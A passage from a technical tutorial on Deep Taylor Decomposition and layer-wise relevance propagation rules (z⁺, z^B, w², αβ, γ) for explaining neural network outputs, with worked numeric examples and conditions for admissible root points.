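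Because the portions are nonnegative and sum to R_j, none of them can exceed R_j, so they all shrink to zero as a neuron is about to switch off. The z-rule lacks this property for neurons with zero bias. With weights (1, −1) and inputs (2.01, 2), such a neuron outputs 0.01, but the z-rule gives relevances of 2.01 and −2, and both drop abruptly to zero once the second input exceeds the first.

This affects whole heatmaps. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* has a small ReLU network that computes the larger of two nonnegative inputs as

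½ max(0, x_1 − x_2) + ½ max(0, x_2 − x_1) + ½ max(0, x_1 + x_2)

At (3, 2) the terms are 0.5, 0 and 2.5. The z⁺ rule gives the 0.5 to the first input and splits the 2.5 into 1.5 and 1, for total relevances of (2, 1). The relevances are (1, 1) at (2, 2) and (1, 2) at (2, 3), and they change smoothly between these points. The z-rule gives (3, 0) at (3, 2) and (0, 3) at (2, 3), with a jump where the inputs are equal. Montavon, Samek and Müller found the same kind of jump in sensitivity analysis and in a single Taylor expansion of the network. They argue that nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations.

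### Which biases give an admissible root

A nonpositive bias guarantees an admissible root, but the root can also be admissible when the bias is positive. To find the exact condition, split the pre-activation at x into two parts:

P_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij⁺ and c_j = b_j + Σ_i x_i w_ij⁻

P_j is the total excitation, and c_j is the pre-activation at the endpoint, where the exciting inputs are zero. For an active neuron R_j = P_j + c_j, so t = R_j / P_j = 1 + c_j / P_j. Each exciting input has the value x_i · (1 − t) at the root, which is nonnegative exactly when t ≤ 1. The root is therefore admissible if and only if

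b_j + Σ_i x_i w_ij⁻ ≤ 0

In other words, the neuron must output zero when all its inputs with positive weights are zero. The condition also rules out a zero denominator for an active neuron, since P_j = 0 would require c_j > 0.

Three different biases show how this works for the example neuron, whose inhibiting input contributes −0.4:

| Bias | Output | Pre-activation at endpoint | t | Root point | Relevances |
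|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.545 | (0.045, 0.409, 0.4) | (0.109, 0.491, 0) |
| +0.3 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.909 | (0.009, 0.082, 0.4) | (0.182, 0.818, 0) |
| +0.5 | 1.2 | +0.1 | 1.09 | (−0.009, −0.082, 0.4) | (0.218, 0.982, 0) |

With a bias of +0.3, the third input is still strong enough to switch the neuron off, so the root is inside the domain. The z-rule removes the inhibition along with the excitation, and with the same bias it needs t = 1/0.7 = 1.43, which puts its root outside the domain.

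At +0.5 the z⁺ root is also inadmissible. With both exciting inputs at zero, the neuron would still output 0.1 because of the bias. The rule assigns this 0.1 to the first two inputs, so their relevances add up to 1.2 although their products add up to only 1.1. The problem can't be detected from the relevances alone, since they are nonnegative and sum to the output. The z⁺ direction yields a positive root only if the condition holds, although Sixt and Landgraf describe it as always yielding one.

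The condition depends on the inputs as well as the bias. With a bias of +0.3, lowering the third input from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the pre-activation at the endpoint to +0.1, and the root becomes inadmissible. The same neuron can therefore have an admissible z⁺ root for one image and not for another. For any positive bias, the condition fails when all the inhibiting inputs are zero. It is therefore guaranteed to hold for every nonnegative input vector only if b_j ≤ 0, although a trained network may never produce the vectors for which it would fail with a small positive bias.

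### Inhibiting and silent inputs

The third input of the example neuron gets zero relevance under the z⁺ rule because it has the same value at x and at the root. It got −0.343 under the z-rule and +0.1 under the w² rule.

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), whose method uses LRP heatmaps during training to teach image classifiers to disregard backgrounds, describes the z⁺ rule as ignoring the negative evidence for a decision. The rule does ignore inhibition when dividing relevance among the inputs, but inhibition still affects the total being divided. If the third input rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the output falls to 0.4 and the relevances become (0.073, 0.327, 0). Each exciting input gets the same fraction t of its product, so the rule in effect deducts the inhibition from all of them at the same rate.

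Whether a uniform deduction is reasonable depends on what the inhibiting input does. In the example by Kindermans and colleagues, the inputs are s + d and d, and the weights (1, −1) remove the distractor d. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, the z⁺ root is (0.3, 0.3), which is the distractor, and the relevances are (0.6, 0). These relevances match the pattern direction, and computing them requires no training data.

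But suppose the neuron has a third input, also with weight 1, that carries a separate signal of 0.6 and no distractor. The inputs are now (0.9, 0.3, 0.6) and the output is 1.2, half from each signal. The z⁺ relevances are (0.72, 0, 0.48). The second input cancels a distractor present only in the first, yet the rule deducts part of the cancellation from the third input's relevance.

A similar error can arise when one input affects several neurons. The network that adds max(0, x_1 + x_2) and max(0, −x_1 + x_2) outputs 6 at (1, 3), where small changes to x_1 don't affect the output. The z⁺ rule splits the first neuron's 4 into 1 and 3 and gives the second neuron's 2 entirely to x_2, for total relevances of (1, 5). It counts x_1's contribution of 1 to the first neuron but ignores its contribution of −1 to the second. The z-rule's relevances of (0, 6) match the network's behavior here more closely,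 and the w² rule's (3, 3) match it less closely.

For users who need to see evidence against a prediction, Montavon, Samek and Müller recommend replacing the z⁺ rule in the hidden layers with the αβ-rule at α = 2 and β = 1, which allows negative relevance.

Inputs of zero get no relevance either, because x_i is a factor in the numerator. At (0, 0.9, 0.2), where the w² rule gave two thirds of the relevance to the input of zero, the z⁺ relevances are (0, 0.6, 0). This is an improvement if zero means that a feature is absent, which is a natural way to interpret a ReLU neuron that outputs zero. However, the rule cannot assign relevance to a feature's absence. A neuron with weights (1, −1) and inputs (0.6, 0) would be less active if the second input were positive, but all the relevance goes to the first.

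### Changes of scale and changes of zero

The z⁺ shares do not depend on the units of the inputs, because changing the units leaves each product x_i w_ij⁺ unchanged. The same is true of the z-rule shares, but not of the w² shares.

This matters inside a network because the scale of a hidden ReLU neuron is arbitrary. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its output ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change, so the network computes the same function. This rescaling changes how the w² rule divides the next layer's relevance but does not affect the z⁺ rule's division.

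Moving the zero point or reversing an input's direction does change the z⁺ shares. Suppose the distractor example encodes its second input as 1 − d instead of d. To keep computing s, the neuron needs weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3, the inputs are (0.9, 0.7) and the output is still 0.6, but the relevances are about (0.34, 0.26). The second input carries the same information about the distractor, but its share rises from zero to 44 percent because it now excites the neuron. A hidden layer could learn either encoding, so zero relevance does not show that an input is uninformative, nor does positive relevance show that it carries signal.

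### Agreement with the older αβ-rule

Bach and colleagues had already published a rule that reduces to z⁺ under suitable conditions. At α = 1 and β = 0, their αβ-rule keeps only the positive products:

R_ij = ((x_i w_ij)⁺ / (Σ_i′ (x_i′ w_i′j)⁺ + b_j⁺)) · R_j

Here the superscript plus takes the positive part of a product or a bias. (The older rule uses α + β = 1 and later papers use α − β = 1, but the two conventions agree at β = 0.) The formula is the same as the z⁺ rule if the inputs are nonnegative, so that each product has the sign of its weight, and the bias is zero or negative, so that b_j⁺ vanishes. With a bias of +0.3, the older formula assigns (0.143, 0.643, 0) to the example inputs, and the bias absorbs the remaining 0.214 of the output.

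DTD thus derives a setting that had already proved more stable on GoogleNet than α = 2 and β = 1, according to Montavon, Samek and Müller. They also note that Zhang and colleagues use the same formula in excitation backprop, another explanation method. The γ rule, a later LRP rule that gives extra weight to positive contributions, approaches z⁺ as its parameter γ grows.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) state in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* that DTD can recover the αβ-rule only when α = 1 and β = 0. For the example neuron, α = 2 and β = 1 give relevances of (0.218, 0.982, −0.6). The root that would produce them is (−0.009, −0.082, −0.2), and every coordinate is outside the domain. When the neuron is less active, the corresponding root can be inside the domain. At inputs (0.1, 0.9, 0.9), for example, it is about (0.08, 0.74, 0.8). The obstacle is therefore that the root is not guaranteed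 to be inside the domain in general, and even when it is, the third input still has negative relevance.

*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) points out that settings with β > 0 also require every neuron to have both positive and negative contributions. In its example, a neuron with a relevance of 12 has no negative contributions. At α = 2 and β = 1, it passes on 24, because it has no negative contributions to receive the −12 that would bring the total back to 12. The relevance of the inputs then sums to 18, although the output is 6. The paper's modified rule uses z⁺ at such neurons, which brings the sum back to 6.

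Software does not always enforce the restriction to nonnegative inputs. Zennit, Anders and colleagues' LRP library, implements z⁺ as the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0. According to its documentation, the original DTD rule considers only positive inputs, but the implementation also accepts negative ones. In a GitHub bug report, a user of another library, Captum, complains that its version of the rule removes negative weights instead of negative products. The two versions agree for nonnegative inputs. But if an input is −0.4 and its weight is −1, the product is +0.4, so the input receives a share of the relevance when negative products are removed and none when negative weights are removed. The z⁺ derivation supports neither version for negative inputs, because moving a negative input with a positive weight toward zero raises the pre-activation instead of lowering it.

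## Bounded pixel values and the z^B rule

The first layer of an image classifier receives pixels, which have both a darkest and a brightest possible value. If l_i is the lowest value that input i can take and h_i is the highest, the input domain is a box, the set of all x with

l_i ≤ x_i ≤ h_i for every i

The bounds depend on how a program encodes the image. Black is often 0 and white 1, but Montavon and colleagues used −0.5 and 1.5 for their handwritten digits.

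None of the earlier rules fits such a box well. The w² root of the example neuron has a first coordinate of −0.1, which is below the value for black on a scale from 0 to 1. This happens constantly with images of handwritten digits, because most of their pixels are already black and the w² rule darkens every pixel that has a positive weight. The z⁺ derivation assumes nonnegative inputs, so it doesn't apply when black is −0.5. The z-rule's root can be admissible, but its relevances can be negative.

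### Walking to the worst corner

DTD again picks an endpoint e and walks toward it from x. For the relevances to be positive, exciting inputs may only decrease and inhibiting inputs may only increase. In a box, each input can move only as far as its bound, so DTD uses the endpoint where they have all gone as far as possible:

e_i = l_i if w_ij > 0, and e_i = h_i if w_ij < 0

This is a corner of the box, and no other point in the box gives the neuron a lower pre-activation. The sum Σ_i x_i w_ij has one term per input, and each input can vary within its bounds independently of the others, so we can minimize the terms one at a time. A term with a positive weight is smallest at l_i, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at h_i. The lowest pre-activation in the box is therefore

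Σ_i (l_i w_ij⁺ + h_i w_ij⁻) + b_j

With v = x − e, the product v_i w_ij is (x_i − l_i) w_ij for an exciting input and (x_i − h_i) w_ij for an inhibiting one. Splitting the weight into w⁺ and w⁻ covers both cases in one expression, called q_ij:

q_ij = (x_i − l_i) w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i) w_ij⁻

Multiplying out the brackets and adding the two parts of the weight back together gives a second form:

q_ij = x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻

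The general formula then gives the *z^B rule*, where B stands for the box:

R_i = Σ_j (q_ij / Σ_i′ q_i′j) · R_j

In words, q_ij is the size of the weight times the distance between the input and its least favorable value. For the example neuron in the box from 0 to 1, the q_ij sum to 1.7, so t = 0.6/1.7 = 0.353:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value x_i | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
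| Weight w_ij | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Corner e_i | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| q_ij | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Root point x̃_i | 0.065 | 0.582 | 0.612 | |
| Relevance R_ij | 0.071 | 0.318 | 0.212 | 0.6 |

The third input gets more than a third of the relevance, although it lowers the output. Its relevance is positive because it lowers the output less at 0.4 than at the root, where its value is 0.612. Under the z⁺ rule, this input stayed at 0.4 at the root and got no relevance.

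The root is 0.38 from x, closer than the z⁺ root, which is 0.49 away. The box also contains an even closer root, (0, 0.7, 0.6), which is 0.3 away.

The second form of q_ij is easier to program. In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues compute the denominators from three matrix products: the image with the full weights, the lower bounds with the positive weights and the upper bounds with the negative weights. The last two don't involve the image. The added terms make the relevances positive, whereas Bach and colleagues added a term to the denominator in their ε-rule only to keep it away from zero.

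### When an admissible root exists

The rule is positive because both products in the first form of q_ij are nonnegative. Inside the box, x_i − l_i and w_ij⁺ are never negative, and x_i − h_i and w_ij⁻ are never positive. The rule is also conservative, like every instance of the general formula, as long as the denominator isn't zero.

If the denominator is zero, every q_ij is zero, so every input with a nonzero weight is already at its corner value. The neuron's pre-activation is then the lowest in the box. If the neuron is off at the corner, it is also off at x and has no relevance to pass on. Montavon and colleagues reach the same conclusion by listing the four ways a single q_ij can be zero and showing that x_i w_ij is not positive in any of them.

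Everything therefore depends on whether the neuron is off at the corner. The DTD paper guarantees this with two conditions: zero must lie within the bounds, l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, and the bias must be zero or negative. Then l_i w_ij⁺, h_i w_ij⁻ and b_j are all at most zero, and so is their sum. But the exact condition is only that the sum is at most zero:

Σ_i (l_i w_ij⁺ + h_i w_ij⁻) + b_j ≤ 0

If this fails, the neuron is active at the point where its pre-activation is lowest, so it is active for every legal image and has no root anywhere in the box. The z^B search can't miss a root that exists. The z⁺ search can, because it keeps the inhibiting inputs fixed. With a bias of +0.5, the z⁺ root of the example neuron was inadmissible, but the z^B root is fine:

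| Bias | Output | Pre-activation at corner | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.6 | −1.1 | (0.065, 0.582, 0.612) | (0.071, 0.318, 0.212) |
| +0.5 | 1.2 | −0.5 | (0.029, 0.265, 0.824) | (0.141, 0.635, 0.424) |
| +1.2 | 1.9 | +0.2 | (−0.012, −0.106, 1.071) | (0.224, 1.006, 0.671) |

At +1.2, all three coordinates of the root are outside the box. The relevances still look normal, and each is larger than its q_ij.

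The exact condition doesn't contain x, so a single check for each first-layer neuron, before making any heatmaps, is valid for all images. The corresponding condition for z⁺ had to be checked for each image when the bias was positive.

A nonpositive bias does not guarantee a root point inside the box if the box excludes zero. Suppose two pixels range from 1 to 2 and feed a neuron with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs at least 1 for every allowed input, so the box contains no root point.

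### Shifting and rescaling the pixels

Before passing an image to a classifier, programs usually normalize its pixels from the 0 to 1 scale by subtracting a mean μ from each color channel and dividing by a standard deviation σ. Rescaling the numbers this way doesn't change the picture, so it shouldn't change the explanation either.

It doesn't change q_ij, provided that the bounds are converted in the same way as the pixels. Write x_i′ = (x_i − μ)/σ and l_i′ = (l_i − μ)/σ. To compute the same function from the new inputs, the neuron needs the weight w_ij′ = σ w_ij. The mean cancels in the difference x_i′ − l_i′, which leaves (x_i − l_i)/σ, and multiplying by the new positive weight cancels σ:

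(x_i′ − l_i′) · σ w_ij⁺ = (x_i − l_i) · w_ij⁺

The same steps work for the upper bound. For the red channel of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the usual values are μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229. Black becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.118 and white becomes (1 − 0.485)/0.229 = 2.249. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) computes the bounds for the image classifier VGG-16 this way. The other two channels have their own means and standard deviations, so their bounds are −2.036 to 2.429 for green and −1.804 to 2.640 for blue. Zennit also takes the lowest and highest possible values, and gets them by passing 0 and 1 through each channel's normalization.

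If all three inputs of the example neuron are red values, normalizing them has these effects:

| | Pixels from 0 to 1 | Normalized pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) | (−1.681, 1.812, −0.371) |
| Weights | (2, 1, −1) | (0.458, 0.229, −0.229) |
| Bias | −0.1 | +0.87 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| z-rule relevances | (0.171, 0.771, −0.343) | (1.711, −0.922, −0.189) |
| z^B relevances | (0.071, 0.318, 0.212) | (0.071, 0.318, 0.212) |

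The z-rule measures every input relative to zero. Zero used to represent black and now represents a medium red, so the relevances change completely. The bias is now positive, which violates the DTD paper's condition even though the neuron still computes the same function. The pre-activation at the corner is still −1.1, so the exact condition still holds. For a first layer that takes normalized pixels, the sign of the bias is therefore weak evidence of whether the z^B rule is valid.

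Inverting the image, so that black becomes white, also leaves q_ij unchanged, because the weight changes sign and the two bounds swap. Under the z⁺ rule, recoding the second input in the distractor example raised its share from zero to 44 percent. If both inputs range from 0 to 1, the z^B rule gives relevances of about (0.34, 0.26) under either coding. This is more consistent but not better here, since the uninformative second input now always gets 44 percent.

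Forgetting to convert the bounds can ruin a heatmap. If a program normalizes the example inputs but keeps 0 and 1 as the bounds, the first input, −1.681, is below the lower bound and its q_ij is negative. The three q_ij become (−0.770, 0.415, 0.314), which nearly cancel, and the relevances are about (11.3, −6.1, −4.6). These still sum to 0.6, so checking the total would miss the mistake, but checking for negative q_ij would catch it.

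### Why a black pixel can be relevant

On a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel is an input of zero, so it gets no relevance under the z⁺ rule. Under the z^B rule, q_ij depends on the weight. If the weight is positive, black is the pixel value that contributes least to the neuron's input, and q_ij is zero. If the weight is negative, black contributes most, and q_ij takes its maximum value, h_i · |w_ij|.

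A neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias detects a bright pixel beside a dark one. At inputs (0.6, 0), the z⁺ rule gave the dark pixel zero relevance. The z^B relevances are (0.225, 0.375), so the dark pixel gets the larger share. That seems sensible for an edge detector, because the output would be zero if the second pixel were as bright as the first.

In his tutorial's example with whole digits, Montavon trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, coded the pixels from −1 to 1 and used the z^B rule for the last step back to the image. The heatmap of a 3 has two red horizontal bars in the empty background next to the digit. Montavon explains that the 3 would likely turn into an 8 if those pixels were different. Similarly, relevance above a 4 marks the gap that distinguishes it from a 9. This interpretation is plausible, and one could test it by filling in the gaps and recording how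 far the score for the original digit falls.

The drawback is that large empty areas can accumulate relevance. Suppose that 20 white pixels each have a weight of 0.5, and 1,000 black background pixels each have a weight of −0.01. Both groups have a total q_ij of 10, so the background gets half of the neuron's relevance. Each background pixel gets very little, but together they produce a faint haze in the heatmap. If those pixels were black in every image given to the network, comparing them with white would be allowed but not very informative. The box excludes impossible pixel values but still allows implausible images. The corner itself rarely resembles a photograph, because every relevant pixel is at one extreme or the other.

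Gray areas have a similar effect. A pixel halfway between its bounds has a q_ij of half the box's width times |w_ij|, whatever the sign of the weight. A pixel receives no relevance only if it is at its worst value or its weight is zero.

### What happens when the box grows

Setting the bounds too wide can change which input is most relevant. Widening the example box from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] without changing the inputs gives q = (2.2, 1.9, 0.6) and relevances of (0.281, 0.243, 0.077). The first input, previously the least relevant of the three, is now the most relevant.

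For a symmetric box from −B to B, the formula simplifies to

q_ij = x_i w_ij + B · |w_ij|

As B grows, the first term becomes negligible and the shares approach |w_ij| / Σ_i′ |w_i′j|. For the example neuron:

| Box | Relevances |
|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | (0.281, 0.243, 0.077) |
| −10 to 10 | (0.298, 0.161, 0.142) |
| −100 to 100 | (0.300, 0.151, 0.149) |
| Limit | (0.3, 0.15, 0.15) |
| w² rule | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) |

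The z^B rule does not approach the w² rule as the box grows in all directions to include every real vector, because the two rules search for a root in different directions. The w² rule uses the nearest root in Euclidean distance, which changes each input in proportion to its weight. The z^B rule moves toward a corner of the box. When that corner is very distant, it is almost equally far away along every axis, so every input changes by nearly the same amount, whatever the size of its weight. In the limit, each input of the example neuron moves by 0.15, and the root is (−0.05, 0.75, 0.55). It is 0.26 from x, slightly farther than the w² root. The limiting shares are the same as those obtained earlier by measuring distance as the largest change in any single input, and they use absolute weights, as Garson's measure does.

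The limit also depends on how the box grows. If the upper bounds stay twice as far from zero as the lower bounds, inhibiting inputs count double, and the relevances approach (0.24, 0.12, 0.24).

If the lower bound stays at zero and the upper bound grows, the box approaches the domain of nonnegative vectors, for which DTD uses the z⁺ rule. But the z^B relevances move away from those of the z⁺ rule, which gives an inhibiting input no relevance. With an upper bound of 10, they are about (0.011, 0.050, 0.538), and in the limit the inhibiting input receives all 0.6, because its distance from the corner grows without bound while the distances of the exciting inputs stay the same.

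So it isn't safe to choose bounds wider than necessary. The bounds are obvious for ordinary photographs, but in a medical scan the largest number that the file format allows may be far above anything in the data. Using that number as h_i would shift relevance toward the inhibiting inputs for no good reason.

### A test on pairs of handwritten digits

In the DTD paper, Montavon and colleagues compared the w² and z^B rules with two older methods on their one-layer digit detector, where the nearest-root expansion had lost much of the output. Each 28 × 56 pixel image showed the target digit and the distractor side by side, and the bounds of the box were −0.5 (black) and 1.5 (white).

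The biases of the 400 hidden neurons were never positive, so both published conditions held. Montavon and colleagues trained the network for 300,000 steps to output 100 if a target digit was present and 0 otherwise. These fixed targets train the network to give every image containing the target digit about the same output, and hence about the same total relevance.

They then plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images, and drew histograms of the individual pixel relevances. If a method is conservative, all points in the first plot lie on the diagonal, and if it is positive, its histogram has no bars below zero.

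| Method | Heatmaps | Sum of relevances | Sign of relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Unbalanced and incomplete, with considerable relevance at the empty border | Not designed to match the output | Positive |
| Taylor expansion at the network's nearest root | Selective, but not fully complete | Well below the output | Mostly positive |
| w² rule | Similar to the nearest-root heatmaps, but blurred and not quite aligned with the digits | Equal to the output | Positive |
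| z^B rule | Blurred, but complete and well aligned | Equal to the output | Positive |

All four methods put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. For the last two, the proofs guarantee that the sums equal the outputs, so the plots can only confirm that the code is correct.

The heatmaps are more informative, although Montavon and colleagues judged them by eye. The w² and z^B heatmaps come from the same network and start from the same hidden-layer relevances, so any difference between them is due to the last step. The z^B heatmaps probably align better because of how the rule treats pixels with positive weights. For a given hidden neuron, the w² rule gives such a pixel the same share whether or not a pen stroke passes through it. Under the z^B rule, the pixel's q_ij is 2·w_ij if it is white and zero if it is black.

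That explanation covers only the positive weights. A black pixel with a negative weight has a q_ij of 2·|w_ij|, even at the border of the image. The rule alone does not keep the background clear of relevance, so the good alignment must also depend on the weights the network learned.

The z^B histogram had a shorter tail than the histograms of the nearest-root methods, so fewer pixels had very large relevances. Montavon and colleagues infer that the rule spreads relevance over more pixels. This fits the formulas, because if two pixels are equally far from their worst values and one has twice the weight, it gets twice the relevance under z^B but four times as much under w².

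Spreading relevance more widely is not always an advantage. In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues also ran the older αβ- and ε-rules on this network. Depending on the settings, those rules left some relevance on the distractor digit or put negative relevance in the black areas. But their heatmaps were sharper than the DTD heatmaps and tended to assign very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that the older rules are better in these respects and leave explaining why to future work.

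The z^B rule has nevertheless become a common choice for the pixel layer. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* recommends it as the default there, with z⁺ in the layers above. Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* describes it as commonly used in a network's first layer.

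## How far the input domain determines the rule

DTD pairs each input domain with a rule, but the example neuron shows that this pairing isn't forced. Its inputs (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) lie between 0 and 1, and so do the roots behind the z, z⁺ and z^B rules. If the domain is the box from 0 to 1, all three roots are admissible. The box also contains a root that is closer to x than any of them:

| Choice of root | Root point | Distance from x | Relevances |
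|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | (0.014, 0.129, 0.057) | 0.85 | (0.171, 0.771, −0.343) |
| z⁺ rule | (0.045, 0.409, 0.4) | 0.49 | (0.109, 0.491, 0) |
| z^B rule | (0.065, 0.582, 0.612) | 0.38 | (0.071, 0.318, 0.212) |
| Nearest admissible root | (0, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.30 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |

Every row uses the same neuron, input and domain, but the third input's relevance ranges from −0.343 to 0.212. Of the rules derived so far, only w² has a root outside this box, at (−0.1, 0.8, 0.5).

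### Finding the nearest admissible root

For unbounded inputs, DTD uses the root closest to x. The same criterion makes sense in a box, where the task is to minimize

½ Σ_i (x̃_i − x_i)² subject to Σ_i x̃_i w_ij + b_j = 0 and l_i ≤ x̃_i ≤ h_i

As in the derivation of the w² rule, we add λ times the equation to the function. For a fixed λ, each input then has its own separate term, a parabola whose lowest point is x_i − λw_ij. If that point is outside the allowed range, the best allowed value is the nearer bound. So

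x̃_i = clip(x_i − λ w_ij)

where clip replaces a number below l_i with l_i and a number above h_i with h_i.

Only λ is still unknown. As λ grows from zero, each input moves in the direction that lowers the pre-activation and stops at its bound, so the pre-activation never rises. It starts at R_j and ends at its value in the corner of the box where it is lowest. If the neuron is off in that corner, the pre-activation must reach zero on the way. That point is the nearest admissible root because the squared distance is convex and the constraints are linear.

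For the example neuron, all three inputs move at first, and the pre-activation falls at a rate of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 per unit of λ. At λ = 0.05 the first input reaches zero and stops, and the pre-activation has fallen from 0.6 to 0.3. The other two inputs lower it at a rate of 2, so λ has to grow by another 0.15 to bring it to zero. This gives the root (0, 0.7, 0.6) at λ = 0.2.

Multiplying each input's displacement by its weight gives the relevances:

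R_ij = min(λ w_ij², q_ij)

Here q_ij is the quantity from the z^B rule, the size of the weight times the input's distance from its worst value. The nearest root therefore gives the w² rule with each input's relevance capped at q_ij. With λ = 0.2, the first input would have a relevance of 0.8 without the cap, but its q_ij is 0.2. If the box is wide enough to contain the w² root, no cap applies and the relevances are those of the w² rule. In the box from −1 to 1, for example, they are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), while the z^B rule gives (0.281, 0.243, 0.077).

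Part of the difference between the w² rule and the other DTD rules comes from a change in the criterion for choosing the root. Using the nearest root throughout would have given the w² rule for real inputs and capped versions of it for the other two domains, all of them conservative and positive.

### What the closed-form rules gain

DTD's fixed search directions avoid this optimization, which Montavon and colleagues say "can be difficult" in general. It is difficult for a whole network, but for one ReLU neuron the only unknown is λ, and sorting the values of λ at which inputs reach their bounds gives the exact answer in a finite number of steps.

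Doing this for every neuron and every image still takes a lot of computation. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, put the number of multiply-and-add operations needed to classify one image with VGG-16 at 15.5 billion, roughly one per connection. The closed-form rules need a few passes of about that many operations each. In the search for λ, the clipped value depends on both the input and the neuron, so every trial value of λ requires a separate operation for each connection. Twenty trials per neuron would take up to 310 billion such operations, which is slow but feasible for a single image.

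A better reason to skip the search is that the nearest root depends on the units of the inputs, even in a box. If the example neuron's first input and its bounds are in millimetres instead of centimetres, the relevances from the nearest root change from (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) to about (0.01, 0.29, 0.29), while those from the z⁺ and z^B rules stay the same. In a hidden layer, the scale of each neuron is arbitrary, so it isn't clear what "nearest" should mean.

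### The limits that the domain does set

The domain still excludes some divisions. To find out which, start from the relevances one would like to have and look for a root that produces them. Let R_ij be any nonnegative numbers that sum to R_j, with zero for inputs whose weight is zero. For the other inputs, set

v_i = (R_ij / R_j) / w_ij

Then v_i w_ij is the desired share, the shares sum to one, and the general formula returns exactly the relevances we started with. The root is

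x̃_i = x_i − R_ij / w_ij

Every nonnegative division of the output therefore corresponds to a root, and for unbounded real inputs all these roots are admissible. The domain alone would even allow all the relevance to go to any single input whose weight isn't zero.

In a box, an exciting input may fall only to l_i, so its relevance can be at most (x_i − l_i) · w_ij. An inhibiting input may rise only to h_i, which limits its relevance to (h_i − x_i) · |w_ij|. Both limits equal q_ij, so a nonnegative division has an admissible root if and only if

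R_ij ≤ q_ij for every i

The z^B rule gives each input the same fraction of its limit. For the example neuron, the limits in the box from 0 to 1 are (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), and each input gets 35 percent of its limit.

These limits still allow very different divisions of the output. The division (0, 0.6, 0) has the admissible root (0.1, 0.3, 0.4), and (0, 0, 0.6) has the admissible root (0.1, 0.9, 1), so the second or the third input can receive the whole output or none of it. Only the first input's limit has any effect, because the other two are at least as large as the output. The nonnegative divisions of 0.6 among three inputs form a triangle. Requiring the first input to get at most 0.2 removes 4/9 of the triangle's area, and the divisions in the remaining 5/9 all have an admissible root.

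For nonnegative inputs without an upper bound, exciting inputs have the limit x_i w_ij, and inhibiting inputs have no limit because they can rise indefinitely. In the example, this domain and the box allow the same nonnegative divisions, because the third input's limit in the box, 0.6, was already the whole output. The z⁺ and z^B rules still give different relevances, so the domain cannot account for that difference.

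The z⁺ rule assigns zero relevance to inhibiting inputs, but the input domain doesn't require this. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the search for a root point as "progressively deactivating positively contributing inputs". The search could instead activate the inhibiting inputs. In the example neuron, raising the third input to 1, which is a possible ReLU activation, switches the neuron off without changing the other two inputs.

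If relevances may also be negative, the domain admits the root (0.55, 0, 1) for the example neuron, which gives relevances (−0.9, 0.9, 0.6). These sum to 0.6, but the first input gets a large negative relevance even though it raises the output. This happens because the first input is higher at the root, 0.55 instead of 0.1, and the changes in the other two inputs bring the neuron's output to zero.

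The domain fixes the relevances in one case, when the limits add up to exactly R_j and every input must therefore receive its full limit. With a bias of +1, the example neuron outputs 1.7, which is the sum of its limits in the box. Its only root there is the corner (0, 0, 1), and the only possible relevances are (0.2, 0.9, 0.6). The same happens in DTD's step from the network's output to the hidden neurons. The output neuron adds up nonnegative inputs with weights of 1 and no bias, so the limits are the inputs themselves and they sum to the output. This is why the domain left a single root in that step but leaves many in the next.

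### The γ rule between z and z⁺

The γ rule shows how a single domain can support infinitely many rules. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way to favour positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. Its search direction is

v_i = x_i (1 + γ) if w_ij > 0, and v_i = x_i otherwise

where γ is zero or a positive number. The general formula then gives

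R_i = Σ_j (x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_i′ x_i′ (w_i′j + γ w_i′j⁺)) · R_j

At γ = 0 this is the z-rule, in which all inputs shrink in equal proportion. As γ grows, the exciting inputs shrink faster than the inhibiting ones, and in the limit only the exciting inputs move, as in the z⁺ rule:

| γ | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (z-rule) | (0.014, 0.129, 0.057) | (0.171, 0.771, −0.343) |
| 0.25 | (0.023, 0.208, 0.154) | (0.154, 0.692, −0.246) |
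| 1 | (0.033, 0.300, 0.267) | (0.133, 0.600, −0.133) |
| 10 | (0.044, 0.392, 0.379) | (0.113, 0.508, −0.021) |
| Limit (z⁺ rule) | (0.045, 0.409, 0.4) | (0.109, 0.491, 0) |

All these roots are admissible, and the domain gives no reason to prefer one value of γ over another. In his tutorial, Montavon sets γ to 0.25 for the lower convolutional layers of VGG-16 and to 0.1 in a small network for handwritten digits. Samek and colleagues prefer positive contributions in convolutional layers for a practical reason. The positive and negative effects of individual pixels can be hard to separate, so they would rather assign relevance to a group of pixels together.

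If all weights are nonnegative, γ cancels from the formula above, and every rule in the family gives the same relevances. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites networks so that every weight is nonnegative and then sets γ to zero.

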